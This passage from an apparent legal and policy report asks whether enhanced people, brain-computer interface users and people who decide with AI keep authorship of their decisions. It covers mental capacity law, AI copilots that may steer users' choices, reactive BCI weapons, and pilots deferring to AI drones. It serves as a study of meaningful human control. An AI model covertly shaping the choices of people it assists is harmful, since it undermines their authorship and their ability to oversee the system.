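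The bar for mental capacity could become harder to meet without a vote in Parliament. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets no minimum score. As Meier and D'Sa explain, the first part of the Act's test is whether a person can understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision, and communicate a choice. Someone may have capacity for a simple decision and lack it for a complicated one. If enhanced bankers made mortgages four times as complicated, more adults would fail this part of the test.

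The Act has a second stage that would protect them, at least for a while. The person's inability must result from an impairment of the mind or brain, so a healthy adult who simply can't understand a mortgage keeps the right to sign it. But in a country where most adults were enhanced, assessors might come to regard an ordinary brain as impaired. To prevent this, a drafter could define impairment by comparison with healthy unenhanced adults and keep that comparison fixed.

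*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* gives a more general reply to Wikler. It argues that classical liberalism allows competent adults to restrict the choices of incompetent ones for their own good, but does not allow enhanced adults to do the same to ordinary ones. This is convincing if competence is a fixed minimum that ordinary adults meet however clever their neighbours become. Wikler's example casts doubt on that assumption, since moving to the city did not make the farmhand any less able. Perhaps it matters more that the enhanced majority created the conditions that ordinary people find difficult. People who make mortgages hard to understand have a duty to explain them, or to sell simpler ones, before they take away anyone's right to sign. The Mental Capacity Act already includes a version of this duty. It requires all practicable steps to be taken to help a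 person decide before anyone treats them as unable to.

The liberal reply also covers only a person's own affairs. A juror has power over somebody else, and states already set qualifications for such roles. An enhanced majority might sincerely believe that defendants deserve jurors who score above 115. If a court drew twelve people at random from the qualified population in the example above, about one jury in four would have no unenhanced member. Even those juries would satisfy a rule reserving verdicts for humans, because every juror would be human. But a bar that excludes 84 per cent of ordinary adults would destroy much of the authority a jury gets from being a group of the defendant's fellow citizens. A high bar is easier to defend for reactor inspectors, provided that it tests the skills the job needs and that an unenhanced person who passes can have the job.

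### Whether cleverer people would matter more

Competence aside, much cleverer people might have higher moral status, meaning that their interests would count for more than other people's. The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts this. He treats moral status as a threshold that anyone meets if they can reason about what to do, or can hold others to account and answer to them in turn. Anyone who meets it is a person, and all persons have equal status. Someone who reasons ten times better would be an enhanced person with the same status as everyone else. According to McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Buchanan points out that people already differ greatly in these capacities and that nobody gives up on equality because of it.

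This does not refute Wikler. A man with severe dementia may keep his full moral status after a court appoints someone to manage his money. Likewise, an enhanced majority could regard ordinary adults as their moral equals but refuse to let them sign legally binding documents.

McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about people who only have more of the same abilities. But self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons seem to have emerged when evolution refined several capacities that animals already had, and they now differ from those capacities in kind. Further enhancement might also produce something new. McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals, and who might directly experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view. If killing one innocent person is permissible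 only when it saves about a thousand others, he finds it plausible that saving nine hundred supra-persons might be enough, and that killing one supra-person might be wrong unless it saved two thousand of us. He finds the belief that there is only one threshold, with all of us safely above it, "too congenial to be true", though he concedes that these speculations prove nothing.

Agar (2012) goes further in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, arguing that there is probably a moral status higher than personhood. He distinguishes strong thresholds, above which no improvement in ability raises a being's status, from weak ones, above which moderate improvements make no difference but large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds when it teaches everyone with middling Spanish in one class and moves students up only when they are much better. If personhood is a weak threshold,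 all existing humans can have equal status even if there is a higher status that none of them has reached. He reasons that we already recognise three levels of status, for rocks, sentient animals and persons, and that there seems to be no limit to how far practical reasoning can improve.

Buchanan challenges others to describe the higher level. Agar answers that ordinary people should not expect to understand it and should defer to sincere beings with better minds, much as a moderately good mathematics student defers to a better one.

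Three levels are weak evidence for a fourth, particularly when the lowest is that of rocks. The appeal to deference is more worrying for anyone writing rules. Other mathematicians can check the better student's proofs, and she gains nothing if 0.999 recurring turns out to equal 1. But suppose the enhanced parole board member described earlier tells her two colleagues that people like her should have the final say. By Agar's account, they could not follow her reasons, and she would benefit if they agreed. A rule could require her to give reasons that her colleagues can assess, though the board would then sometimes have to reject a good argument that only she understood.

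Agar expects that such beings could rightly sacrifice ordinary people for their own benefit, as medical researchers now sacrifice rhesus monkeys, so he concludes that creating them would be wrong. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to the claim that such beings are possible but disputes Agar's conclusion, because the people harmed could be compensated or the benefits could outweigh the harm.

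If Agar is right about status, enhanced people would have a stronger claim to protection, but as with emulations, that would not give them a claim to power.

### Fukuyama and human nature

The political theorist Francis Fukuyama thinks enhancement threatens equality more directly. On his view, people have equal rights because they share a human essence that matters more than their differences in race, beauty or intelligence. This essence is not any single ability, so nobody can say which parts of it are safe to alter. If some people made themselves superior, they might claim superior rights, and those left behind could no longer appeal to a shared nature. Agar notes that Fukuyama fears posthumans might enslave humans.

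Critics answer that equality is a principle about how to treat people, not a claim that they are alike. Some people are born strong and others with diseases that kill them young, and both have the same rights. McMahan also doubts that species can be the basis of moral status. Most people think it is permissible to treat embryos in ways they would never allow for adults, although both are human. And if moral status did depend on species, and enhanced people differed enough to form a new one, we would need a biologist to tell us how much they mattered, which McMahan finds odd.

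The critics seem right about the principle, but Fukuyama may still be right about politics. People find it easier to respect those whose lives they can imagine, and a wide gap in ability might weaken that respect even though it gives nobody a good reason to abandon it. A legislature that shared this worry could enact that becoming cleverer gives nobody extra votes and takes away nobody else's rights. It could do so without trying to define human nature, which would probably lead to something like Jaynes's trouble with pacemakers.

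### Enhancement that changes a person's values

An enhanced person may also come to want different things. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* (Davies, 2017) discusses Agar's prediction that radical enhancement would weaken people's attachment to what they now value. If a woman were radically enhanced and her husband were not, she might find their shared pastimes too simple and relate to him somewhat as an adult relates to a child. If both were enhanced, their interests might diverge. Davies thinks this prediction is too pessimistic but agrees that it should make many people hesitate. He also argues that the worry has little to do with specifically human values, since people can also dread acquiring other human values, as when a young radical fears becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father.

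Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, argue that some enhancements cannot be chosen rationally. They hold that a choice is rational, by the chooser's own values, only if she knows enough about where it will lead. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they care about. Her examples include having a first child. Lyreskog and McKeown argue that some cognitive and moral enhancements would be transformative in this sense, so an unenhanced person could not even imagine what she was choosing. She would be like a game-show contestant who must pick the box with more money in it, knowing only that one is orange and fluffy and the other purple and shiny.

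One could object that people can have good reasons to choose an experience they cannot imagine. A couple might want a child partly to find out what being parents is like. Even if the argument survives this objection, it gives no reason to stop the changed person from deciding for others. If it did, parents could not serve on juries. How well she judges after the change is a separate question from whether she chose it rationally.

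The public also needs less information about an enhancement than the person who undergoes it. Suppose voters elect a woman to a school board because she cares about children who struggle, and a year later she has a radical enhancement. She could not know beforehand what being enhanced would be like. The voters only want to know how she will vote, and they can learn a good deal about that by watching her or others who have had the same procedure.

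The argument does weaken any consent that people gave before the change. Voters chose an official with certain values, and if she could not foresee her new ones, neither could they. It would be reasonable to make her stand for election again. Nobody proposes a by-election whenever an official changes her mind after a divorce or a religious conversion, but a medical procedure has a date and a provider, so a rule can identify it. Somebody else may also have paid for the procedure in the hope of changing her votes.

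### The patient with two settings

In a Dutch case, a man's mental competence depended on the settings of his brain stimulator. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old with advanced Parkinson's disease who had received deep brain stimulation (DBS) three years earlier. The stimulation let him move, but it also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help. When doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed.

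No intermediate stimulation setting gave him both a clear mind and a working body. Without stimulation he was lucid but bedridden, and would have to live in a nursing home. With it he could move around but was manic, and would have to live in a chronic psychiatric ward. His doctors considered him competent to decide about his treatment when the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He chose the ward and was legally committed to it, as he wished.

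The doctors were right to ask him with the stimulation off, because only then could he weigh the alternatives. His terrible symptoms at the time did not invalidate his choice, since he would have to live with them in the nursing home and was in a good position to know how bad they were. He was competent to decide to live on the ward, but that decision did not make him competent while manic, and once there he was no fitter to manage his debts than before. An official might likewise make a free and well-informed decision to have a procedure that left her unfit for office.

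Knowing what to do is harder when someone is competent in both states but gives a different answer in each. Meier and D'Sa invent a patient called Ruth, who has bowel cancer and a stimulator for Parkinson's disease. With the device on, her mood is low and she refuses a demanding operation that might prolong her life. With the device off, she feels able to face the operation. She understands her options equally well in both states.

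Meier and D’Sa propose five ways to proceed. Doctors could follow the preference Ruth expresses in her usual state, or her latest decision, or her earliest. They could record her reasons in one state, show them to her in the other and ask her to decide again. Or they could change the treatments on offer until she chose the same one in both states. Meier and D’Sa do not say that any of these is best in general. Ruth cannot compare her two answers from a neutral position, because the device is always either on or off.

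The choice is somewhat easier when the decision affects other people, because there is more reason to worry about manipulation. Imagine Ruth is a regulator who must approve or reject a chemical plant, and she is more cautious with her device on. If her latest decision counts, the company can keep asking for new hearings until it finds her with the device off. If her earliest counts, whoever schedules the first hearing has the advantage. Redesigning the options may not help, since she may have to say yes or no. For a very serious decision, it would be worth showing her the reasons she gave in the other state, though doctors would have to switch the device at least once and wait, sometimes for hours, for the effects to settle.

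Her usual state is the best default. Her medical needs determined it before the company applied, and the people who appointed her knew her in that state. The settings should then stay the same from the start of the hearing until she decides. If her health requires a change, a colleague could take over. It matters who controls the settings, because it may not be her. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, observe that DBS patients depend largely on their doctors to adjust the device, whereas patients on medication can stop taking it.

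Such a rule could easily become an excuse to keep people with Parkinson's disease out of public life. Meier and D'Sa insist that having a stimulator is no reason to doubt a patient's capacity, and that a competent patient may refuse to change its settings without losing the right to decide. Officials with stimulators should have the same protection unless there is evidence that the device affects their judgement in a way that matters for the job.

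Where there is such evidence, the timing of the assessment matters as much as the result. Courts and agencies usually check a person's fitness once, when they select a juror or appoint an inspector, and assume that the person's mind will stay much the same. If someone's judgement depends on a device's setting, courts and agencies need to assess her with the setting she will use when she decides, and again after any major change. A certificate she earned with the device off is weak evidence of her fitness to grant a licence with it on.

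## Brain–computer interface users: whether the device carried out their decision

With users of brain–computer interfaces (BCIs), the drafter's worry is whether the recorded decision is the user's own. When someone signs a form with a BCI, the software estimates what she wants, and the estimate may be wrong or include something she never thought of. Signing with a pen leaves very little room for such errors. If the law reserves the decision for her, somebody must be able to establish that the device did what she decided.

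### From brain signal to action

The process has four steps: recording, decoding, correction and execution. Electrodes record the brain's electrical activity, either from inside the skull or through a cap on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). A cap requires no surgery, but the skull weakens the signal. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, a paralysed participant with an implant moved virtual fingers to an average of 76 targets a minute and used them to fly a virtual drone. In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a paralysed man wearing an EEG cap needed about ten seconds to reach one target with a cursor. The tasks were different, but a weaker signal generally leaves more for software to fill in.

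Decoding turns the recorded signal into a command. Lee and colleagues, engineers at UCLA, asked the man to try to move his left leg, his right leg or both, or to keep still. They trained software to convert the signal patterns into cursor movements to the left, right, up or down. People look where they want the cursor to go, and eye movements show up in EEG recordings, so software that seems to decode intentions may be decoding eye movements instead. To prevent this, the researchers put the prompts at random places on the screen, so that the direction of his gaze did not indicate which leg he was trying to move. This precaution would be important on a ballot, because voters also look at the names of candidates they dislike.

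Mistakes in recording and decoding are mostly noise, so the resulting action is one that neither the user nor anyone else chose. Correction is more worrying. A model uses the context to replace a noisy output with a likely one, much as a phone corrects typing. If the cursor wobbles towards a "send" button, the model moves it the rest of the way. The model will usually be right, since people tend to act as they have before, but it is most likely to be wrong when they want something unusual. If a regulator had approved forty licences in a row and wanted to refuse the next one, the device might steer her towards approving it.

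Finally, a machine carries out the command. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* notes that users often give only a high-level command, which a robotic arm or exoskeleton then executes using its own sensors. This is harmless if the machine chooses only the arm's path. But if a user commands "pay the invoice" and the software picks the account and the date, the software has made part of the decision.

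### What an AI copilot adds

The UCLA team's study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, measured how much difference such software can make. Three healthy people and the paralysed man, who could not move his legs, performed two tasks through an EEG cap, with and without AI "copilots". In one task they moved a cursor to any of eight targets and held it there for half a second. The copilot here had learned by trial and error to push the cursor towards one of the targets. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a January 2026 review, reports a 3.9-fold gain in speed for the paralysed man and a 2.1-fold gain for the others.

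The other task was to move coloured blocks with a robotic arm. A camera located the blocks and the crosses where they belonged. Whenever the user steered the arm to within 2.54 centimetres of a block or cross, it picked up or put down a block by itself. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) gives the results for moving a single block. The paralysed man failed in all 32 attempts without the copilot and succeeded in 10 of 32 with it. The healthy participants succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts without it and 63 of 80 with it.

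He did much better when he had to move four blocks in a set order. He could not do this without the copilot, but with it he took about six and a half minutes, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). The January review puts his success rate at 93 per cent. One likely reason he did better is that a single-block attempt ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere, whereas in the longer task he could pick up a misplaced block and try again.

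This evidence comes from one patient, in seven runs of the longer task. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), noted that the study had no control group and that its tasks did not resemble everyday activities. He also said that the AI helps without taking control from the user. That seems mostly right for the robotic arm. Neighbouring blocks were at least twelve centimetres apart, so once the patient had steered the arm to within 2.54 centimetres of one, he had in effect chosen it, and the copilot only supplied the grip. In one early run, though, the arm used a different rule that took account of his steering direction, and it picked up the wrong block.

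The cursor copilot comes closer to choosing for the user, because it has to pick a target before her cursor reaches it. Lee and colleagues suggest that future copilots could infer a person's goal from the structure of the task, her past movements and camera images. That would help someone who wants a drink, but on a ballot, a copilot that learned from her past choices would pull the cursor towards the party she voted for last time.

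### Language models that finish the sentence

Speech BCIs depend even more on correction. The software decodes a paralysed person's attempts to speak into probable speech sounds, and a language model then picks the words that best fit both the sounds and ordinary English. In 2023, a system developed at Stanford misidentified about one word in four with a 125,000-word vocabulary. A year later, a team at UC Davis reported about one error in forty words for a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles.

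Getting one word in forty wrong is acceptable in conversation but more worrying in a contract. If errors fell independently, a twenty-word sentence would contain at least one about 40 per cent of the time. A language model also tends to make fluent errors, which are harder to notice. Listeners ask a speaker to repeat gibberish, but nobody would query "I do consent" from a woman who had tried to say "I don't consent". The usual safeguard is to show her the text and let her reject it before the system speaks or sends it, but this works only if she has the time and energy to check.

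Some speech BCIs decode words that the user only imagines saying, so they might also reveal a thought she did not want to express. Particle News' *AI powered brain interfaces hit milestones in speech and motor control* describes a Stanford system that does not decode inner speech until the user thinks a personal keyword. Such a keyword could be useful in law as well as for privacy, since it separates considering a sentence from saying it.

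Bradford Smith, who cannot speak because of ALS, was the third person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. He types with the implant, and Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Elon Stan* that he also had Musk's chatbot Grok draft some of his replies on the social media platform X. Smith wrote, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

That is a reasonable position, and plenty of people without implants could say the same about their emails. The implant matters because it affects how much effort it takes to change a draft. Someone who types quickly can rewrite a clumsy draft in a minute, but someone who types slowly may be tempted to accept a sentence that is nearly right. Smith's replies are his if he read them and chose to send them, but a reader can't assume he would have chosen the same wording himself.

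### Why it is not enough to ask the user

A BCI user's own report of whether an action was hers may not be reliable, because her sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action, can mislead her. In 2015, Nathan Evans and colleagues in Lausanne had people control a BCI while the researchers varied how closely the feedback on the screen matched the decoded signal. People usually felt less in control when the two didn't match. But when the mismatch corrected an action they were controlling badly, the feeling of control could remain strong, or even grow as the correction grew.

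People in that situation seem to judge whether an action was their own largely by whether the result is the one they wanted. A user would therefore experience a good copilot's help as her own skill. This is pleasant, and harmless if she had a clear goal beforehand. It is a problem if her goal was vague, because she may mistake the copilot's suggestion for her own idea.

Users care about control when they notice that they lack it. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes systems in which a brain signal only triggers a fully automatic movement. These systems can outperform direct control, but earlier research cited in the paper found that users preferred to have more control themselves. A user's complaint that "I didn't do that" is therefore good evidence that something went wrong, while her satisfaction is weaker evidence that the device worked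 as it should.

### Koecke's two ways to fire a gun

The most demanding test of authorship comes from the law of war. Under the standard of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, a human must understand what a system does and be able to direct or stop it. Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, asks whether a soldier who fires a weapon through a BCI has that control, and finds that the answer depends on the kind of signal.

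She imagines a soldier with a neural implant and an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun. With an active BCI, he looks around through the vehicle's camera, finds a target and fires the gun by imagining that he is pressing a button with his right hand. With a reactive BCI, he watches a series of images of the surroundings, one every 200 to 500 milliseconds. His brain responds to a target about 250 to 500 milliseconds after he sees it, before he is aware of recognising it, and that response fires the gun. He can disconnect from the system at any time, but he cannot cancel a particular shot.

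Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons and means of warfare, so Koecke first has to show that the arrangement falls into one of these categories. She argues that the soldier is part of a weapon system, because an enemy could fire a captured rifle but could not use this vehicle without the soldier's brain. She does not consider him a weapon himself, because he remains free to act and can stop taking part. On her account, he is therefore both a combatant and a component of a means of warfare, and the review covers the whole arrangement, including him.

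She then applies two rules of targeting. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians, and proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The soldier with the active BCI can hesitate and look again, so he can follow both rules as well as any other soldier. To show what may go wrong with the reactive BCI, Koecke borrows an example from Noel Sharkey, a critic of autonomous weapons. A man without a uniform fires a rifle near some soldiers, but he is shooting a wolf that took one of his goats. The soldier's brain might respond to the rifle before he could consider why the man was firing. Koecke also cites a 2017 experiment in which people were told to engage figures carrying guns and spare the unarmed. Median error rates ranged from 5 to 12 per cent. At two images a second, even 5 per cent would mean six errors a minute, though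 some of these would be failures to engage armed figures.

Koecke argues that testing a soldier before deployment is not enough, even if his quick responses in simulations nearly always match the judgments he makes later, when he can study each image at leisure. In her view, the Protocol requires constant care to spare civilians, which a test before deployment cannot supply, and the army has an obvious precaution available, which is to let the same soldier decide consciously. She also rejects the argument that war is getting too fast for conscious decisions, because a ban would bind both sides and an army that chooses faster weapons cannot use the resulting speed as an excuse.

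Koecke therefore requires that the soldier be able to supervise his own quick responses. Using a model by the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, she asks whether he understands the system, can choose when to use it, and can adjust it and abort an attack once it is running. The reactive BCI can meet every requirement except the last. The signal that fires the gun is also the earliest sign of his response, so he has no chance to veto it. She concludes that reactive BCIs of this kind are unlawful from the outset and that active ones are lawful.

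### How far her reasoning holds

Koecke's claim that the soldier becomes part of the weapon system is the weaker half of her argument. A rifle that unlocks only for its owner's fingerprint is also useless to an enemy who captures it, and hardly anyone would call the owner a component of the rifle. Koecke replies in effect that a rifle works by itself once someone pulls the trigger, whereas the BCI needs the soldier's brain to carry the signal. But a rifle also depends on the soldier's body, since a finger has to pull the trigger. She could reach the same result by reviewing the interface and how people use it, without classifying the soldier as part of the weapon.

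Her claim that he remains a combatant is stronger, and it carries over to civilian life. Someone is no less a person or an official because a machine depends on her brain. Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022) raise a harder problem in *Cyborg Soldiers*. Lawyers normally think of a weapon as a tool that serves a human intention, but a BCI that also sends information to the brain may help form that intention.

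The lack of a veto is a serious defect in the system Koecke describes, but it comes from the system's design rather than from the use of reactive signals. The vehicle could mark the target when the soldier's brain responds, then wait two seconds for him to cancel. This would restore the control she says he lacks, though it would sacrifice most of the speed that made the reactive BCI attractive.

Some paralysed people write with reactive BCIs. Letters flash on a screen while the user concentrates on the one she wants, and her brain responds about 300 milliseconds after that letter flashes. This response is involuntary, but she chooses which letter to attend to and can delete any letter the software gets wrong. A statute that accepted only active BCIs would exclude her for no good reason. Koecke warns that her two categories are simplified and that newer systems combine both kinds of signal.

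Active BCIs also pass her review rather easily. A soldier who imagines pressing a button has made a decision, but the reviewer largely assumes that the computer reads it correctly. If the decoder mistakes idle thoughts about the button for the command, the gun fires even though the soldier hasn't decided to fire. The paralysed official from the start of this report, whose implant registered "approve" while she was still thinking, was using an active BCI.

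Quick, involuntary brain responses might be most useful for stopping an action. A soldier's brain might register a child in the line of fire before he could consciously give an order to stop, and a false alarm would cause a delay rather than a death. Koecke's claim that a reactive BCI can at best equal an active one in sparing civilians may therefore be true of opening fire but not of stopping it. A sensible rule could let an involuntary response halt an action but require a deliberate command to begin one.

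### Enemark on pilots who supervise drones

BCIs might help people supervise AI systems that are otherwise too fast for them. The military ethicist Christian Enemark advises against this use in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*. He considers a fighter pilot accompanied by up to five armed drones that use AI to fly and identify targets. The pilot is supposed to catch their mistakes, but during a battle she may have no time to check a list of targets and may approve one that is really a civilian aircraft. Enemark says that operators' excessive trust in the machine was partly why the American Patriot air defence system shot down friendly aircraft in the past.

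A BCI could help because the brain reacts sooner than the hand. The pilot could cancel a strike without reaching for a switch and receive the drones' data without reading them on a screen. Enemark accepts that this might save civilians, but thinks two dangers outweigh this benefit. A captured pilot with an implant might still be able to summon a drone, so her captors would have a reason to kill her or cut the device out. Lubell and Al-Khateeb suggest that soldiers should be able to switch such implants off, and that captors should be able to check that nothing is being transmitted, though they admit this would be hard to do securely.

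The other danger is that the pilot's decision might not be her own. If the AI's data went straight into her brain, she might come to feel at one with the system she was supposed to supervise. Overriding it would then make no more sense to her than overriding her own judgement. She would formally be in charge but would follow the AI's lead. Lubell and Al-Khateeb also fear that her decision might amount to nothing more than carrying out the AI's commands, and they call for research into whether users can tell its input from their own thoughts.

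Enemark's opponents can reasonably reply that the pilot without a BCI may not be exercising much moral agency either. If she approves every target because she cannot keep up, she is already following the AI. Enemark himself quotes a RAND study's prediction that BCIs might become the only way for humans to stay effectively involved in decisions in war. The merging he fears would come mainly from information sent into the brain. With a BCI that only reads signals, the pilot could cancel a strike quickly but would still learn about it from a display, which she could doubt as she would any other instrument.

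The reply is a good argument against banning all BCIs in the cockpit, but it doesn't answer Enemark's worry about two-way devices. Nobody has built the system he describes, so his prediction is speculative, but the Lausanne experiment gives it some support because people there could feel in control of actions the software had corrected. Enemark would rather require drones to be slow or simple enough for an unaided pilot to control. Whether an air force could accept that limit depends on what its enemies do. A licensing board isn't under attack, so if an AI system produces applications faster than the board can read them, the board can let them wait. It doesn't need to accept a device that writes into its members' brains.

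### A working test

A drafter could combine these arguments into a test with four requirements. The user must consciously intend the action, the system must show her what it is about to do, she must have time to stop it, and the system must keep a record.

Nobody can observe her intention directly, but the system can require a command that is hard to give by accident, such as imagining moving her hand and then, after a pause, her foot. If the decoder wrongly registered each signal once in fifty attempts, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly register both only once in 2,500. The errors might not be independent, because tiredness or a drifting signal could affect both. A copilot that predicted her approval would certainly affect both, so it should have no part in the confirmation.

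The display should show the payee, the amount and the date, taken from the order the bank will execute and not from an AI system's summary of it. It should also mark anything the software filled in. If the user asked to pay the invoice and the software chose the account, the display should highlight the account number.

Users must have enough time to stop an action. A five-second warning doesn't help someone who needs ten seconds to reach a button. If she does nothing, the payment should not go out. Stopping should also be easier than starting, and should not depend on the software that may have gone wrong. Afina (2019) argues in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology* that users of AI-connected BCIs must have an unconditional power to override them. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues,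 2025), for example, a participant in California drove a real car around a closed course in Michigan by moving a cursor. For simulated town traffic, the researchers added a separate click command that brought the car to a full stop.

Dividing a long action into steps also helps. In *Concurrent control of natural and robotic limbs through a tactile-encoded brain-computer interface*, published in July 2026, a participant directed two extra robotic arms while their own hands were busy. The participant told one arm to pick up a cup, the other to drop a straw into it, and the first to put the cup back. The arms' movements were automated, but each stage began only after a command, so a mistake could be caught before the next stage.

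The record should contain the decoded command, any change the software made to it, what the display showed and when she confirmed it. If she later says she never approved the payment, an investigator can find out whether the decoder misfired or she changed her mind. Without a record, the investigator would have to weigh her account against that of the manufacturer, which would own the device's data.

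Koecke's reactive gun fails this test because it shows its user nothing and the user can't stop it. Smith's replies on X would pass if he read each one before sending it. The test establishes only that the device did what its user told it to do. The user may still have told it to approve whatever an AI system recommended, as people without implants also can.

### Votes and contracts

A test of conscious intention designed for large public payments would be cruel if a state applied it to everything a disabled person does. Most voters mark their ballots unsupervised, and some tick the wrong box, but nobody asks them to prove that they consciously intended their choice. If a paralysed woman had to prove this before her vote counted, she would lose part of her legal capacity (her power to exercise rights and make binding choices) because she votes through a brain–computer interface.

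The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, by contrast, gives a reason to accept the device. It requires states to recognise disabled people's legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to give them the support they need to exercise it. It also provides for disabled voters to have help from a person of their choice. If her brother can mark the ballot on her instructions, even though he could secretly vote for someone else, it would be odd to reject a device shown to make fewer mistakes than he does.

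For voting, then, election officials should test the device rather than the voter. They could use mock ballots to check that it favours no candidate, with any feature that learns from past choices switched off. On election day, the voter would see her completed ballot and could change it as often as she liked. The device should keep no record of how she voted, because a record would compromise the secrecy of the ballot.

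Officials also shouldn't set a minimum signal quality for BCI users. The UCLA team briefly tested two other people with paralysed legs and could not decode their attempted leg movements well, though they stressed that other movements might have worked. They also had to abandon one day's session with the man who moved the blocks, because he had severe phantom pain and they could not train a good decoder. If that had been polling day, a rule that let him vote only through his BCI would have stopped him from voting. He needs early voting or a human assistant as a backup.

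Records also raise a privacy problem outside the polling station. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which mainly concerns human rights such as mental privacy and freedom of thought. A log of raw brain signals might reveal an illness or a passing thought unrelated to the decision. The record should therefore include the decoded command and the confirmation, but not the signals behind them unless the user agrees.

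Contracts need a different balance, because the other party relies on them. Suppose a man with a speech BCI agrees to sell his flat, and the language model changes the price. If he is bound whatever the software did, he carries a risk that other sellers do not. If he can cancel whenever he likes by blaming the device, buyers will avoid him, and a rule meant to protect him will make it harder for him to sell. He could have a short period after seeing the final terms in writing to correct a decoding error. After that, the contract should bind him unless there is a record of the device making an error.

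## People who decide with AI: how much of the decision must be theirs

The person in a human–AI hybrid passes nearly every status test, so a drafter concerned about hybrids needs an authorship test. France's 1978 data protection law contained a simple one. It barred courts from basing a decision that involved assessing someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The European Union generalised the rule in 1995 and later included it in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

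### Decisions based "solely" on a machine

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a typical case. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can generally contest the result, give their side and ask for a human to intervene.

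Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't define a human, and most of the argument has been about the word "solely" in its phrase "based solely on automated processing". European data protection authorities advised in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful rather than token. A decision therefore still falls under Article 22 if an employee simply approves every score, even though the employee is human.

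Regulators enforce the rule. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 825 million euros. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2022 the company's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings. The authority said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first, and Uber said it would appeal. Because the complaint was about the lack of any prior review, we can learn little from the case about how careful a review must be.

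In a harder case from Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms, withheld the rest as trade secrets, and said its clients made the actual decisions.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, rejected that last argument. The German court had found that banks refused a loan after a low score "in almost all cases". The Court held that when a score plays such a determining role, calculating it is itself an automated decision, even if somebody at the bank makes the final choice. Otherwise firms could escape Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The scoring company would say it had only prepared a decision, and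 the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The Court in effect tested who made the decision by looking at how often the bank's result followed the score, without asking what its employees had been thinking. This test is practical because a bank's records would normally contain both the scores and the results. But the records look the same whether an employee never opens the file or reads every page and agrees with the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how the banks behaved. The same score might therefore count as a decision when SCHUFA sends it to one bank, but only as advice when it goes to another whose staff often depart from it.

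In February 2025 the Court added that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and must take any claim of trade secrecy to a regulator or court. The European Commission then proposed to loosen Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The first compromise draft from the member states' Council seems to have dropped that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its position on the package in October 2026, but Parliament had not yet adopted one (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), so the existing text of Article 22 still applies.

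Britain relaxed its rule in February 2026 and now allows most significant automated decisions, with safeguards, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. But its statute now defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, which makes the authorship test, previously only guidance, part of the law. Under California's more specific rules, which bind businesses from January 2027, human involvement requires somebody who knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

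### Necessary people and people who can step in

Lawyers and engineers often describe a person as "in" or "on" the loop, but they mean different things by it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) instead classifies people by their causal role in the decision. A human is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is corrective if the process produces a decision by default and she can only prevent or change it. For example, an official is constitutive if software holds a payment until she approves it, and corrective if the software pays after ten minutes unless she objects.

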